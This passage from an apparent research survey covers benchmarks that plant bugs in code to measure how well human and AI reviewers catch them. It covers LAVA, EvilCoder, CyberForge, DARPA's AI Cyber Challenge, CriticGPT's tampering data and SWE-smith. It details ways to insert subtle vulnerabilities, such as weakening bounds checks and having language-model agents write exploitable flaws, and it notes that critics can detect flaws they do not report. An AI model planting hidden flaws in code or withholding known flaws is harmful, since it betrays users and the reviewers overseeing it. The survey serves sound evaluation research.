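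Many of the bugs in `who` also shared an attack point. The symbolic-execution tool looks for new code to cover, so its search did not direct it back to the same point for the rest. Whether these are thousands of bugs or a few depends partly on how a bug is defined. LAVA counts every pairing of a DUA with an attack point as a separate bug because a tool has to analyze the program differently to reach each one. A person reading the code might describe many of them in a single comment.

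The tools found only two bugs in common, which the researchers took as a sign that LAVA does not favour one way of searching. The code that LAVA adds to save a DUA sometimes contains accidental memory errors. The tools found some of these, so the researchers had to remove them and rerun the test. They measured missed bugs but not false alarms. They also did not expect LAVA ever to insert errors in a program's logic or cryptography, because such errors aren't simply a matter of attacker-controlled data reaching the wrong place. This matters for reviewers, who are supposed to catch logic errors. Later evidence also suggests that LAVA's bugs are easier to find than natural ones.

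### Removing checks, placing templates and undoing fixes

Another way to create a vulnerability is to disable a program's existing safety checks. *EvilCoder* (Pewny and Holz, 2020; first presented in 2016) describes a system that searches C code for risky operations, such as copying a variable number of bytes. The system traces the data backwards to see whether an attacker controls its source, such as a file or a network connection, and looks for safety checks along the way. It then randomly picks a check and a way to disable it.

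In EvilCoder's example, a program reads a length from a file, exits if the length is over 256, and otherwise copies that many bytes into a 256-byte buffer. EvilCoder can delete the check, move it to an unrelated path or put it after the copy. It can also weaken the check, for example by changing the condition `length > 256` to `length > 512`, or to `(char)length > 256`, which is never true because a `char` cannot hold a number that large. Valid inputs still work because the original check rejected only invalid ones.

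Several of these edits look like ordinary slips, and a deleted check leaves no suspicious code behind, so EvilCoder's output is better suited to testing human or AI reviewers than LAVA's magic numbers. However, EvilCoder analyses the code without running it and doesn't produce an input that exploits the inserted bug, so it doesn't prove that the bug is exploitable. Pewny and Holz found between 22 and 158 pairs of an attacker-controlled source and a risky operation in each of four open-source projects, and they estimated that they could insert at least a hundred bugs into each. They didn't confirm those bugs individually, but they supported the claim by showing that EvilCoder could recreate a known vulnerability in the image library libpng from the repaired version.

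If another check still protects the program, the inserted bug is harmless and distorts recall just as an equivalent mutant does. For this reason, Kashyap, Ruchti and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation*, considered EvilCoder unsuitable for estimating recall. They also saw a risk of bias, because a tool that shares EvilCoder's blind spots would never be tested on the bugs that EvilCoder could not create.

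Bug-Injector runs the program to guarantee that the bugs it inserts are real. A person first writes a template containing a piece of faulty code, the variables it needs and the conditions under which it misbehaves. The system runs the program's tests and records the values of the variables at every statement. It then searches the recordings for a point where the conditions hold, inserts the code there using the program's own variables, and runs the test again to validate the bug.

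One Bug-Injector template copies data to a null pointer, which points to nothing. In the text-search program grep, Bug-Injector found a point where the variable `lastout` was null and another variable was greater than 1, and it inserted a `memcpy` call that used both. Because the null value came from grep's own code, a tool has to follow grep's data flow to detect the bug. A human reader might skip that analysis and ask why grep needs the copy at all. The inserted code also included the comment "POTENTIAL FLAW", which an experimenter would have to delete.

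Kashyap and colleagues used the bugs to test Clang Static Analyzer and Infer, two tools that inspect code without running it, and found that both missed bugs of kinds they should be able to detect. They questioned LAVA's requirement that a bug should appear only on rare inputs. The requirement makes sense for testing fuzzers, but it has no benefit for testing tools that don't run the code, and some famous vulnerabilities, including Heartbleed, are in code that runs on most inputs. It doesn't help in testing code reviewers either, because a vulnerability that is easy to trigger can be hard to notice in the code, and vice versa.

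Two other fuzzer benchmarks, FixReverter and Magma, start from mistakes that programmers have made. FixReverter looks for code that matches a known pattern of security fix and undoes it, so the kind of mistake is natural even though the particular bug is new. Magma puts old natural bugs back into newer versions of the programs that once contained them. That gives it the strongest claim to realism, though it shares the limits of any collection of historical bugs. Code written since a fix may block the path to the bug, so both approaches still need a triggering input to prove that the bug works.

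### Vulnerabilities written by language-model agents

Templates and rules limit the kinds of bugs a system can make. A language model can write almost any kind, but the result then has to be confirmed as a bug. Two related teams, both including NIST researchers, chose very different ways to confirm this.

Lbath, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *AVIATOR*, described a system that works on one C or C++ function at a time. They had asked three security researchers how they would insert a flaw by hand, and split the job into the same stages. Nine language-model agents and four ordinary software tools do the work. Given a sound function and a type of weakness to insert, AVIATOR goes through these steps:

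1. An agent describes what the function does and where untrusted data might enter it.
2. A tool loads a description of the weakness from a catalogue of 133 types.
3. Another agent lists whatever currently prevents that weakness, such as a bounds check or careful memory handling.
4. An agent rewrites the function to introduce the flaw. As a guide it gets four similar functions, each in a sound and a vulnerable version.
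5. A further agent repairs cut-off code and removes edits that only change comments.
6. A tool compares the old and new versions. If nothing of substance has changed, the system tries again.
7. Other agents review the difference, with warnings from a tool that analyses the code without running it, and either accept the flaw, repair it or start over. The system makes at most ten correction attempts.

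On one set of 38 test programs, a single agent that did everything inserted the requested weakness 31% of the time, while the full sequence of agents succeeded 85% of the time. Training the agent that writes the flaw on 3,789 pairs of sound and vulnerable functions raised this to 91%. On 34 simpler programs, the trained system succeeded 95% of the time. For both sets, the oracle was a formal verification tool, which analyses a program mathematically instead of trying inputs.

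That tool could not handle functions taken out of large real projects, so three of the researchers judged a sample of 100 by hand. They could decide 97 cases and found the intended weakness in 90 of them, or 93%. They judged whether a weakness was present, which is a lower bar than showing that an attacker could exploit it, since code elsewhere in the project might well prevent any harm. The system took only 4 hours and 37 minutes to generate 5,000 vulnerable functions on eight graphics processors.

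*CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter test. It edits whole C and C++ projects and accepts a vulnerability only if the changed project still passes all its own tests and a generated attack works on the changed version but not on the original. The projects come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, which supplies build instructions for each one. The team kept 100 projects whose tests all passed five times in a row.

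CyberForge chooses where to insert bugs in two ways. The first method uses OSS-Fuzz's records to find functions that a fuzzer can already reach, and ranks them by how likely a bug there is to matter and to be triggered. A language-model agent then weakens an existing safety check with one small edit, such as shifting a limit by one, without adding branches or touching a second file. It must also write an attack that exploits the bug. The second method searches the project more widely, either for functions that resemble historical vulnerabilities or with agents that each specialise in one family of weaknesses. After making the edit, the agents trace how an attacker's data could reach it and try to build an input that reaches it. If they fail repeatedly, they insert a different flaw.

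CyberForge produced 1,034 accepted vulnerabilities in 16,172 attempts, or about 6%. They cover 80 projects and 63 types of weakness. The team also tested a simple version of the more exploratory method that gave an agent a single try. Its edits compiled and passed the project's tests 68.2% of the time, but none passed the full check. With all the retries and analysis, 7.5% passed. Under both methods, attempts failed most often because the attack never worked.

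The gap between 93% and 6% mostly reflects the difference between the two oracles. Some of CyberForge's rejected edits may be real vulnerabilities that the agents failed to exploit, and some of AVIATOR's successes might fail CyberForge's check. For measuring recall, rejecting a real bug only wastes computing time, because reviewers never see it, whereas accepting a harmless edit corrupts the ground truth. CyberForge's stricter oracle is therefore the better choice whenever the project can be built and run.

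CyberForge's bugs would also suit a code review in other ways. The project's tests don't catch them, which is usually true of bugs that reach a reviewer, and 944 of the 1,034 change only one continuous block of lines. The team compared which functions the edits touch, and found the bugs about as similar to one set of real vulnerability fixes as two sets of real fixes were to each other. This supports the claim that the edits are realistically local, but doesn't show whether they look suspicious to a reader. The team created the vulnerabilities as training data and used them to train models to repair code. It didn't test how many a reviewer would catch.

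### The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public contest built around inserted vulnerabilities was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, and DARPA announced its results in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the contest in *SoK*, using the organisers' data and the teams' code.

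The scored part of the final had 48 challenges from 24 projects, including the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers' record listed 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. People wrote most of these by hand, using old vulnerabilities for ideas, so that the language models in the competing systems couldn't have seen them in training. A few were natural bugs that were discovered while the organisers were preparing the challenges.

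In 16 of the challenges, a vulnerability could be anywhere in the project. In the other 32, the systems had to look for vulnerabilities in a proposed change, as in a pull request. These changes contained 30 of the 63 vulnerabilities. Eight of the changes and seven of the 16 whole projects had no inserted vulnerability. The organisers used the changes without inserted bugs to see whether the systems would find unknown natural ones.

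These changes would make poor controls in a test of code reviewers. They ranged from 3,200 lines to more than a million, while the changes with an inserted vulnerability had 163 to 1,407 changed lines, so a reviewer could have guessed from length which were which.

To get credit for finding a vulnerability, a system had to submit an input that triggered it, usually by crashing the program. Patches earned more points. Wrong submissions reduced a team's score on that challenge only slightly, by 6% if half were wrong. A system could also submit a patch without a triggering input, and three teams built theirs to do this. In shadowsocks, a network proxy, three systems fixed vulnerabilities they had no triggering input for, because five overflows repeated the same mistake in one function and fixing the pattern fixed them all. Some systems also grouped crashes too coarsely to tell the five apart,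 so they could miss points for bugs that a reviewer would have covered in one comment.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 inserted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The average cost per task was about $152. DARPA first announced 70 inserted vulnerabilities, then corrected the number to 63 after the competition's administrator reviewed the record. With the original count, the same 54 discoveries would have meant a recall of 77%.

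The 86% is the combined result of seven systems, so it overstates what any one of them would catch. It also depends on how difficult the organisers made the bugs. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer setup without language models on each vulnerability, for up to six hours per entry point into the program, and found 34 of the 63 in three runs. They found 30 of 40 in C but only 4 of 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow complicated formats. The organisers made many of the C bugs easy on purpose, to test patching and the ability to recognise duplicates. Several vulnerabilities were back doors marked with the word "flag", as in a hacking contest, which a reader of the code would probably notice at once.

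The competing systems found 22 vulnerabilities that the fuzzer setup had missed, 15 of them in proposed changes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the language models, which could read a change, work out what was wrong with it and build an input that triggered the flaw. In one case the input had to satisfy a pattern-matching rule before the program reached the faulty line, which random changes to a file almost never do. Finding flaws in proposed changes is the part of the contest closest to code review. It is harder than code review because the systems had to build an attack, while a reviewer can just point to a faulty line, but it is easier because the systems knew they were looking for security flaws.

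Some systems missed bugs for reasons that had little to do with their ability to find them. Building Wireshark for the contest took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably contributed to two leading systems failing partway through the final. Another system discarded a valid attack on a Linux component after trying it once, because the program crashed only on the second run. The results date from August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues note that language models became much better at finding vulnerabilities in early 2026.

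The systems also found natural vulnerabilities that the organisers hadn't known about. DARPA counted 18 at the time, six in C projects and 12 in Java, and the teams supplied 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten projects, 12 of them patched, with every team finding at least one. These discoveries don't count towards the 86%, and there is no separate recall figure for them.

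## How did OpenAI use tampered code to train and test critics?

LAVA and CyberForge run a program to prove that an inserted bug is real. The few dozen lines of code in a chatbot's answer usually come without tests or build instructions, so OpenAI relied on people instead. A contractor inserted a bug into the code and described it, and raters then judged whether a review had pointed out that bug. OpenAI had first tried this approach on summaries of ordinary texts.

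### Misleading summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes training language models to point out flaws in summaries that covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The models learned by imitating critiques that OpenAI's contractors had written. The researchers wanted to know whether people would find more flaws with the models' critiques than without them.

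People who saw eight model-written critiques of a summary listed about 50% more flaws. But they might have accepted a few wrong critiques, and nobody had a reliable record of the flaws in each summary. The researchers therefore asked contractors to write summaries with clear errors that would take a reader a long time to find. A writer might contradict a hard-to-find passage or leave out an important detail that was easy to overlook. Each writer also recorded the critique that a careful reader should make, usually one per summary.

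Six contractors then looked for flaws in the summaries for each question. Two got an honest summary written by a person, two got a misleading one, and two got one written by a model. One contractor in each pair also saw the model's critiques. Afterwards, the writer of the misleading summary checked whether the contractors had found the intended flaw and whether their other objections were valid.

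People working alone found the intended flaw 27% of the time, and people with the model's critiques found it 45% of the time, with a standard error of 5 percentage points on each figure. The share of objections that were valid barely changed (73% without help, 71% with it), so the critiques did not lead people to accept many more false claims. The 27% is low given that the researchers set no time limit and asked people to take long enough to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time. However, the texts were up to 3,840 tokens long (nearly 3,000 words), and the instructions also told people to read only as much as they needed.

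The intended flaw is fairly safe ground truth because the writer knows what they did to the summary, but the validity of someone else's objection is only the writer's opinion. Saunders and colleagues list the lack of ground truth among their limitations, and contractors who compared critiques agreed only about 75% of the time. Summaries are also easy to judge. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people need only about ten minutes for one, so a model has little room to help. The researchers suggested moving to harder tasks with more objective answers, such as code.

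### Tampering with ChatGPT's answers

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues did this with CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. It reads a user's question and ChatGPT's answer, then quotes parts of the answer and comments on each. The questions and answers came from OpenAI's training data for ChatGPT. The researchers kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python, and gave the critic only the largest block of code from each.

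Most of the critic's training examples started with a person inserting a bug, which the researchers called tampering. It worked like this:

1. A contractor received a user's request and ChatGPT's code.
2. The contractor edited the code to insert a subtle bug.
3. The contractor wrote an explanation of the bug, as if they had caught it in code review.
4. The contractor ran an AI critic on the code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic kept finding the bug, the contractor tried a trickier one.
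5. The contractor compared several critiques of the tampered code and ranked them.

One example starts with a request for a function that makes a list of *n* lists:

```python
# Before tampering
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

# After tampering
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

For *n* = 3, the output of both versions prints as `[[], [], []]`. The original returns three separate lists, whereas the tampered version returns the same list three times. If the caller adds the number 5 to the first list, the original's output becomes `[[5], [], []]` and the tampered version's becomes `[[5], [5], [5]]`. The tampered version would pass a test that checked only the returned value. Python programmers really make this mistake, and none of Google's five mutation operators would produce it.

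The diagram that contains this example also shows a function called `reverse_list`, which returns `input_list[:-1:]`. In Python, that expression drops the last item and keeps the others in their original order, while `[::-1]` would reverse the list. This may be a mistake in the diagram, but ChatGPT's answers also contain natural bugs, and a contractor who inserts one bug may not notice the others.

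The check against an AI critic mainly removes bugs that the critic almost always finds, because a bug passes if the critic misses it at least once in three attempts. If the critic catches a bug with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the bug passes with probability 1 − *p*³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes 87.5% of the time, and one that it catches nine times in ten still passes 27% of the time. The researchers did not strictly enforce the check, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for the critics and for themselves.

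Screening bugs this way also affects any recall measured on them. If the contractors discard bugs that one critic always catches, that critic will score lower on the rest than on the full set. The contractors screened many of the bugs against ChatGPT and many others against an early version of CriticGPT, so a comparison between those two models depends partly on how many bugs they screened against each. They didn't screen the bugs against human reviewers, so any bias in the comparison between people and models should work against the models.

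### From rankings to a trained critic

In the last step, the contractor saw four critiques of the tampered code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth, the "gold critique", consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- Did it point out the inserted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain a nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint?
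- Did it contain a false alarm?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

The researchers call the first measure critique-bug inclusion. It is recall on the inserted bug, with a person deciding whether the critique describes that bug. Contractors who had inserted several bugs rated each one separately. The second question partly covers bugs that nobody inserted, since a rater who notices one can mark down the critiques that missed it. The contractors tended to rate their own gold critiques higher than other people did, but they sometimes rated a model's critique as more helpful or comprehensive than their own.

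The researchers then trained a reward model to predict how highly a contractor would rank a critique. Next, they used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Because the reward is a prediction of the overall ranking, it includes no fixed number of points for naming the inserted bug. The inserted bug matters because it helps the contractor rank the critiques well.

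The data contains about 7,300 tampered answers with three model-written critiques each, and about 5,700 unmodified answers with four each, based on dividing the published token totals by the average lengths. Tampered answers averaged about 400 tokens, and 95% were no longer than 660, so they were far shorter than most pull requests.

The researchers also wanted to control how many problems a critique reported. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include any given bug, but also more likely to include false alarms. They developed a method called Force Sampling Beam Search, which makes the critic start quoting a piece of the code so that it has to find something to comment on. The method samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and makes the critic add another quotation to each. After four rounds there are 28 critiques (4 from the first round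 and 8 from each of the other three). The system scores each critique by multiplying its number of quoted passages by a constant and adding the reward model's score, then picks the highest. A larger constant favours longer critiques, which raises recall and lowers precision. With the usual setting, CriticGPT quoted four passages on average.

### Why the researchers wanted inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues expected several problems with the simpler plan of having contractors rank critiques of ChatGPT's unmodified answers. Contractors might prefer a critique for its style, be unable to check an obscure claim, or fail to notice that every critique had missed something important. Many answers would also have no serious flaws, so the critic would learn little from critiques of them.

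With an inserted bug, the contractor knows about one serious flaw in advance and can quickly see which critiques found it. This made the ratings more consistent. Contractors agreed more about whether a critique had found the reference bug than about whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or raised a false alarm. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code came from ChatGPT's low-rated answers, and agreed much more often when it contained an inserted bug with a description. Those two cases differ in both the code and the information given to raters, so the description may not explain all of the improvement.

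The researchers also trained critics on unmodified answers alone. These critics did far worse at finding both inserted bugs and natural bugs that a person had already caught. The researchers suspect that inconsistent rankings produced a worse reward model. The result on natural bugs is useful evidence because training on artificial bugs could easily have helped only with artificial bugs. But GPT-4 scored this comparison by imitating the human raters, and the researchers tried only one compute budget.

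### What the critics and the contractors caught

The researchers tested the critics on a held-out set of tampered answers and a set of answers with natural bugs. The second set came from ChatGPT's training, where a rater had given each answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem. The researchers call these natural bugs "detected bugs."

To compare the critics with people, the researchers asked contractors to review the same code. The contractors came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years of Python experience. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors, who had a description of the reference bug, then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

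Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers read some of the human critiques and found that the biggest factor was that contractors working alone made fewer comments. The contractors also sometimes lacked necessary knowledge, such as how a particular Python library worked, and some of the inserted bugs were very hard to find. The researchers note that some people could surely beat the models, but that these contractors represent the people who were doing this work for OpenAI.

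Secondary accounts of the study report that CriticGPT caught 85% of the inserted bugs and people caught 25%. The paper's text gives neither figure, but both numbers appear as labels in its charts. The 85% is on a chart that rates the critics on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 300-point lead means winning 1 / (1 + 10^(−300/400)), or 85%, of comparisons. It measures how often a critic is preferred and doesn't directly measure bugs caught. The 25 is an axis mark on the neighbouring chart, which does show bugs caught. An appendix chart plots the models' catch rates on an axis marked at 70% and 80%, so the rates were probably in that region, but it gives no exact values.

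The text does give figures for how often raters preferred one critique to another:

| Code under review | Comparison | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs | Model's critique against a contractor's | More than 80% |
| Detected bugs | CriticGPT's critique against a contractor's | 62.8% |
| Detected bugs | Contractor helped by CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% |
| Detected bugs | CriticGPT's critique against ChatGPT's | 62.7% |

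Two comparisons in the table round to 63%. In the paper's abstract, 63% is how often CriticGPT's critiques were preferred to people's. In OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), it is how often they were preferred to ChatGPT's. Neither figure is the share of bugs caught. The announcement attributes part of CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT to fewer nitpicks and false alarms.

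The models' lead over people was much smaller on detected bugs than on inserted ones. This could be because the detected bugs were easier, since a person had already caught every one of them. Raters judged human critiques comprehensive more often on detected bugs than on inserted ones, and they considered the inserted bugs more severe. Alternatively, CriticGPT may have learned to find the sort of bug that contractors insert. The researchers saw evidence of this in the version trained with reinforcement learning but without the search. Relative to ChatGPT, that version did better on inserted bugs than on detected ones, and it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

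This probably happened because raters rewarded critiques that found the inserted bug and marked down those that added doubtful complaints. If contractors seldom insert a certain kind of mistake, a critic gains little in training by looking for it. On detected bugs, the version without the search was sometimes less comprehensive than ChatGPT. ChatGPT had received more training, so the researchers also trained a version of it with an amount of training closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT beat that version on precision and recall, even on the detected bugs. Training on inserted bugs carried over to natural ones, but better to some kinds than others.

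When a contractor worked with CriticGPT, the review form already contained the model's comments. Contractors often deleted some of them, and less often added their own. These teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. Their main advantage over CriticGPT was fewer false alarms and nitpicks, although they still raised more than unaided people did.

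### A second look at "flawless" answers

Neither test set contains natural bugs that the first reader missed. To look for missed problems, the researchers ran CriticGPT on a large share of the ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated flawless. Most of these tasks did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of those cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check, a second contractor rated supposedly flawless answers without a critique and gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time.

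The 24% applies only to answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, while the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general. If the critic had commented on half of the answers, the 24% would be only 12% of the whole set, not counting any problems it missed. The people who rechecked the answers CriticGPT flagged had also read an argument that the answer was flawed, and OpenAI acknowledges that contractors sometimes make mistakes after seeing a critic's false alarm. The comparison shows that the critic was good at picking out answers worth checking again, but it doesn't measure its recall.

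### Could a classifier spot tampering?

Inserted bugs would be a poor test if the edits left obvious traces, such as a change of style. To check for such traces, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a piece of code had been tampered with. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on tampered and untampered code, so that guessing scores 50%. Small models did poorly, and accuracy rose smoothly with model size. The researchers concluded that there was no trivial way to detect the tampering.

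The larger models' success is harder to interpret because a classifier can succeed either by recognising the bug, as a good reviewer does, or by noticing that two people seem to have written the code. Balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. To rule out the second explanation, an experimenter could have contractors make harmless edits to other answers and check whether the classifier labels those as tampered.

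The classifiers had a second purpose. Saunders and colleagues had found that a model could be better at telling that a summary was flawed than at explaining the flaw, and this gap did not shrink as the models grew. That is worrying for anyone who relies on a model's critiques, because they may leave out flaws the model can detect. However, Saunders and colleagues also suggested that a model might recognise a contractor's writing style and predict that this person's summaries tend to be worse, without detecting any flaw.

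For code, by contrast, the researchers took the tenth of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, and the critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of them. The classifier had rated this code clean with high confidence, so critics that found the bug were clearly not depending on its ability. The researchers concluded that a classifier's score was a poor estimate of a model's knowledge of the code, and left the question to future work.

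### Where the critics didn't help

The researchers also tried the critics on competition programming problems, which have test suites. They sampled solutions from ChatGPT until they had pairs in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which solution in a pair was correct, and couldn't run the code. Some also saw a critique of each solution.

The critiques made no significant difference. People did worse as the problems became harder, with or without critiques. The researchers suspect this was because they put more computation into the solutions than into the critiques. They sampled many solutions to find each pair but gave the contractors only one critique per solution. They also used an early critic without the search procedure.

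This experiment has some advantages over the main ones. The bugs are a model's natural errors, a test suite determines which solution is wrong, and each pair includes a correct program on which a critic could raise a false alarm. But a failing solution to a hard problem is unusually difficult to review when it looks right, and the contractors had less time and fewer tools than in the main study. The result is a reason to doubt that success on inserted bugs carries over to the hardest natural ones. It doesn't show that the critics fail on ordinary natural bugs, since they did well on the detected natural bugs.

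The researchers also note that the code was short and never spread over several files. The inserted bugs could usually be pointed out in one place, while real bugs can involve many distant lines. The rate of false alarms was still quite high. The researchers assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data and so to better models, but didn't test this. A critic could instead introduce consistent errors into the ratings. The researchers consider the difference between inserted bugs and natural model errors a key issue, and suggest training models to do the tampering so that the bugs look more like a model's own mistakes.

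### From short answers to whole repositories

By December 2025, OpenAI had an automated reviewer for real pull requests. Trębacz, one of the researchers behind CriticGPT, described it with colleagues from the team behind Codex, the company's coding agent. They explain that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. The new reviewer can read the whole repository and run code, while earlier automated reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little context. When the researchers gave GPT-5 these abilities, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further.

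The team optimised the reviewer for precision first, and wrote down a formula for when a comment is worth making. The expected benefit of a comment is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and that a false alarm does as much harm as losing another 10 minutes, through distraction and lost trust. If a real bug would take an hour to deal with later, the comment is worth making when its chance of being right is above 15/70, or 21%. If the bug would take only 15 minutes, the chance has to be above 60%. If it would take 5 minutes, even a comment that is certain to be right only breaks even. A reviewer that follows this rule will deliberately leave some real bugs unreported, and each of them would count as a miss in a recall test. Users can also instruct a reviewer to report only the most critical problems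 or as many as possible, so a recall figure describes the reviewer together with its instructions.

When a model checks code during another model's training, Trębacz and colleagues want to catch as many mistakes as possible and can accept more false alarms, since no developer has to read them. These checks can also use extra information about the task. The team therefore treats checking code during training and reviewing it for developers as separate jobs, unlike the CriticGPT project, which aimed to help the people who rate training data.

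To measure recall, the team used human-verified comments that an earlier code review model had made on OpenAI's own codebase, rather than inserted bugs. The developers who wrote the pull requests had confirmed the high-severity issues. The researchers then varied how much computation the new reviewer could use and counted how many of the known issues it found. Even with a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the known issues. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms.

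Recall was consistently higher on human-written code than on code written by Codex, and it fell faster on Codex's code when the reviewer had less computation. The researchers suggest that model-written code may be harder to check. Codex and the reviewer also use the same underlying model for different tasks, so a misunderstanding that led to a bug could make the reviewer overlook it. But the two sets of known issues may differ in other ways, because an earlier model chose the issues in both.

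The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The researchers took this as a sign that the reviewer remained similarly effective on model-written code, although these rates don't count missed bugs.

Another problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a test set made from known issues can't show whether a new finding is correct. Suppose a set of pull requests contains 100 serious bugs, of which the earlier model found 40. A new reviewer finds 36 of those 40 and another 20 that nobody knew about. Its recall on the test set is 90%, but it has caught 56 of the 100 bugs. A second reviewer that finds only the same 36 also scores 90%. Under strict scoring, the better reviewer scores worse, with a precision of 36 out of 56.

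The same limit affects the experiment with extra computation. If the reviewer used that computation to find bugs that the earlier model had missed, its recall on the test set would not change. A person has to check such findings one at a time before they can count. The team had people judge the reviewer's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects and tally the incorrect comments and the most important ones. That method can count bugs that no earlier reviewer found, but it doesn't measure recall.

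## Can language models write realistic bugs?

The CriticGPT researchers suggested that models could insert the bugs instead of contractors, so that the bugs would look more like a model's own mistakes. Several teams have since used language models to produce bugs, mostly by instructing a model to break working code, keeping a model's failed attempts at ordinary programming tasks, or training a model to write bugs for another model to repair.

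These teams wanted practice material for models that repair code. In their setups, a failing test shows that the code has a bug, and a repair succeeds if the test then passes. None of the teams measured whether a reviewer would notice the bugs, but anyone who wants an easy source of bugs for testing reviewers also has to ask whether those bugs resemble natural ones.

### Telling a model to break working code

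Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, described a system that turned 128 open-source Python projects into about 50,000 repair tasks for $1,360. The system changes a working project, runs its tests, and keeps the change if at least one test that used to pass now fails. The changes come from five methods:

| Method | Changes that broke a test | Bugs kept | Median lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|
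| A model edits a function to insert a bug | 56.0% | 17,887 | 3 |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 24 |
| A program applies a fixed rule | 40.2% | 15,641 | 5 |
| A model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 14 |
| A program combines several of the bugs above | 96.9% | 10,092 | 11 |

The first method prompts a model to write a subtle logical bug that will break existing tests. The prompt includes three suggestions drawn at random from a list of nine, such as shifting a loop boundary by one or mishandling an empty input. It also forbids comments pointing out the bug, which the models otherwise tended to add.

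The fixed rules resemble mutation operators, but some are much cruder and produce mistakes few programmers would make. One shuffles the lines of a function, and another swaps the two branches of an `if` statement.

Undoing old pull requests is closer to how bugs arise, since some of those pull requests fixed natural bugs. Reversing the old edit directly usually failed because the surrounding code had changed, so the researchers gave a model the old edit and the current file and asked it to rewrite the file without the edit. They tested this on 100 known repair tasks from the web framework Django and recreated 92, of which 84 broke exactly the same tests as the originals. However, many pull requests add features, and undoing one of those leaves a program with a missing feature rather than a mistake in its code.

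SWE-smith compared the methods by training small models, each on 507 successful repairs of one kind of bug, and testing them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The model trained on undone pull requests fixed 9.2% of the issues, compared with 8.8% for rewritten functions, 8.6% for rule-made changes and 5.7% for bugs written on request. The rule-made bugs were almost as useful for training as the undone pull requests despite being less realistic, so usefulness in training is a poor measure of realism.

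In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent, powered by Claude Sonnet 4, a whole project and asked for a bug that nobody could reliably find by reading the code. The prompt suggested shared data, global variables and objects that change unexpectedly. Most of the resulting bugs were either errors in tracking the program's state or accidental changes to shared data. The mix of bugs a model writes on request seems to depend heavily on the examples in the prompt, so a reviewer's recall on such a set would partly reflect what the prompt's writer had in mind.

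### Keeping the mistakes a model makes by accident

Another option is to ask a model for correct code and collect its mistakes. SWE-smith has a model rewrite functions from their descriptions, and 35% of the rewrites broke a test. These bugs are natural because the model made them by mistake, and the failing tests show which rewrites contain them.

Sonwane and colleagues applied the idea to whole projects. They prompted an agent to choose, plan, and implement a new feature with related changes in at least two files, and told it not to break anything. They then ran the project's existing tests and recorded a bug if any failed. According to the paper's diagram, if every test passed, the agent had to keep changing the code until one failed.

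A change that adds a feature looks much more like a pull request than a requested bug does. The average feature touched 4.2 files and added 416 lines, about half of them documentation, while the requested bugs averaged 1.3 files and 12 lines. When a language model sorted the bugs into ten types, the feature bugs were distributed much like bugs from real projects. SWE-smith's bugs more often had faulty logic and conditions.

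The feature bugs were also harder to repair. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41.4% of them, compared with 54.6% of the requested bugs and 65.9% of SWE-smith's. GPT-5 found the three sets difficult in the same order, but the older GPT-4o did worse on the requested bugs than on the feature bugs. When the researchers gave a model extra training on 1,200 repairs of feature bugs, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.9% to 51.9%. Training on 1,200 repairs of requested bugs did not raise the score. The two-point gain is ten issues out of 500, so this is modest evidence that accidental bugs are more realistic.

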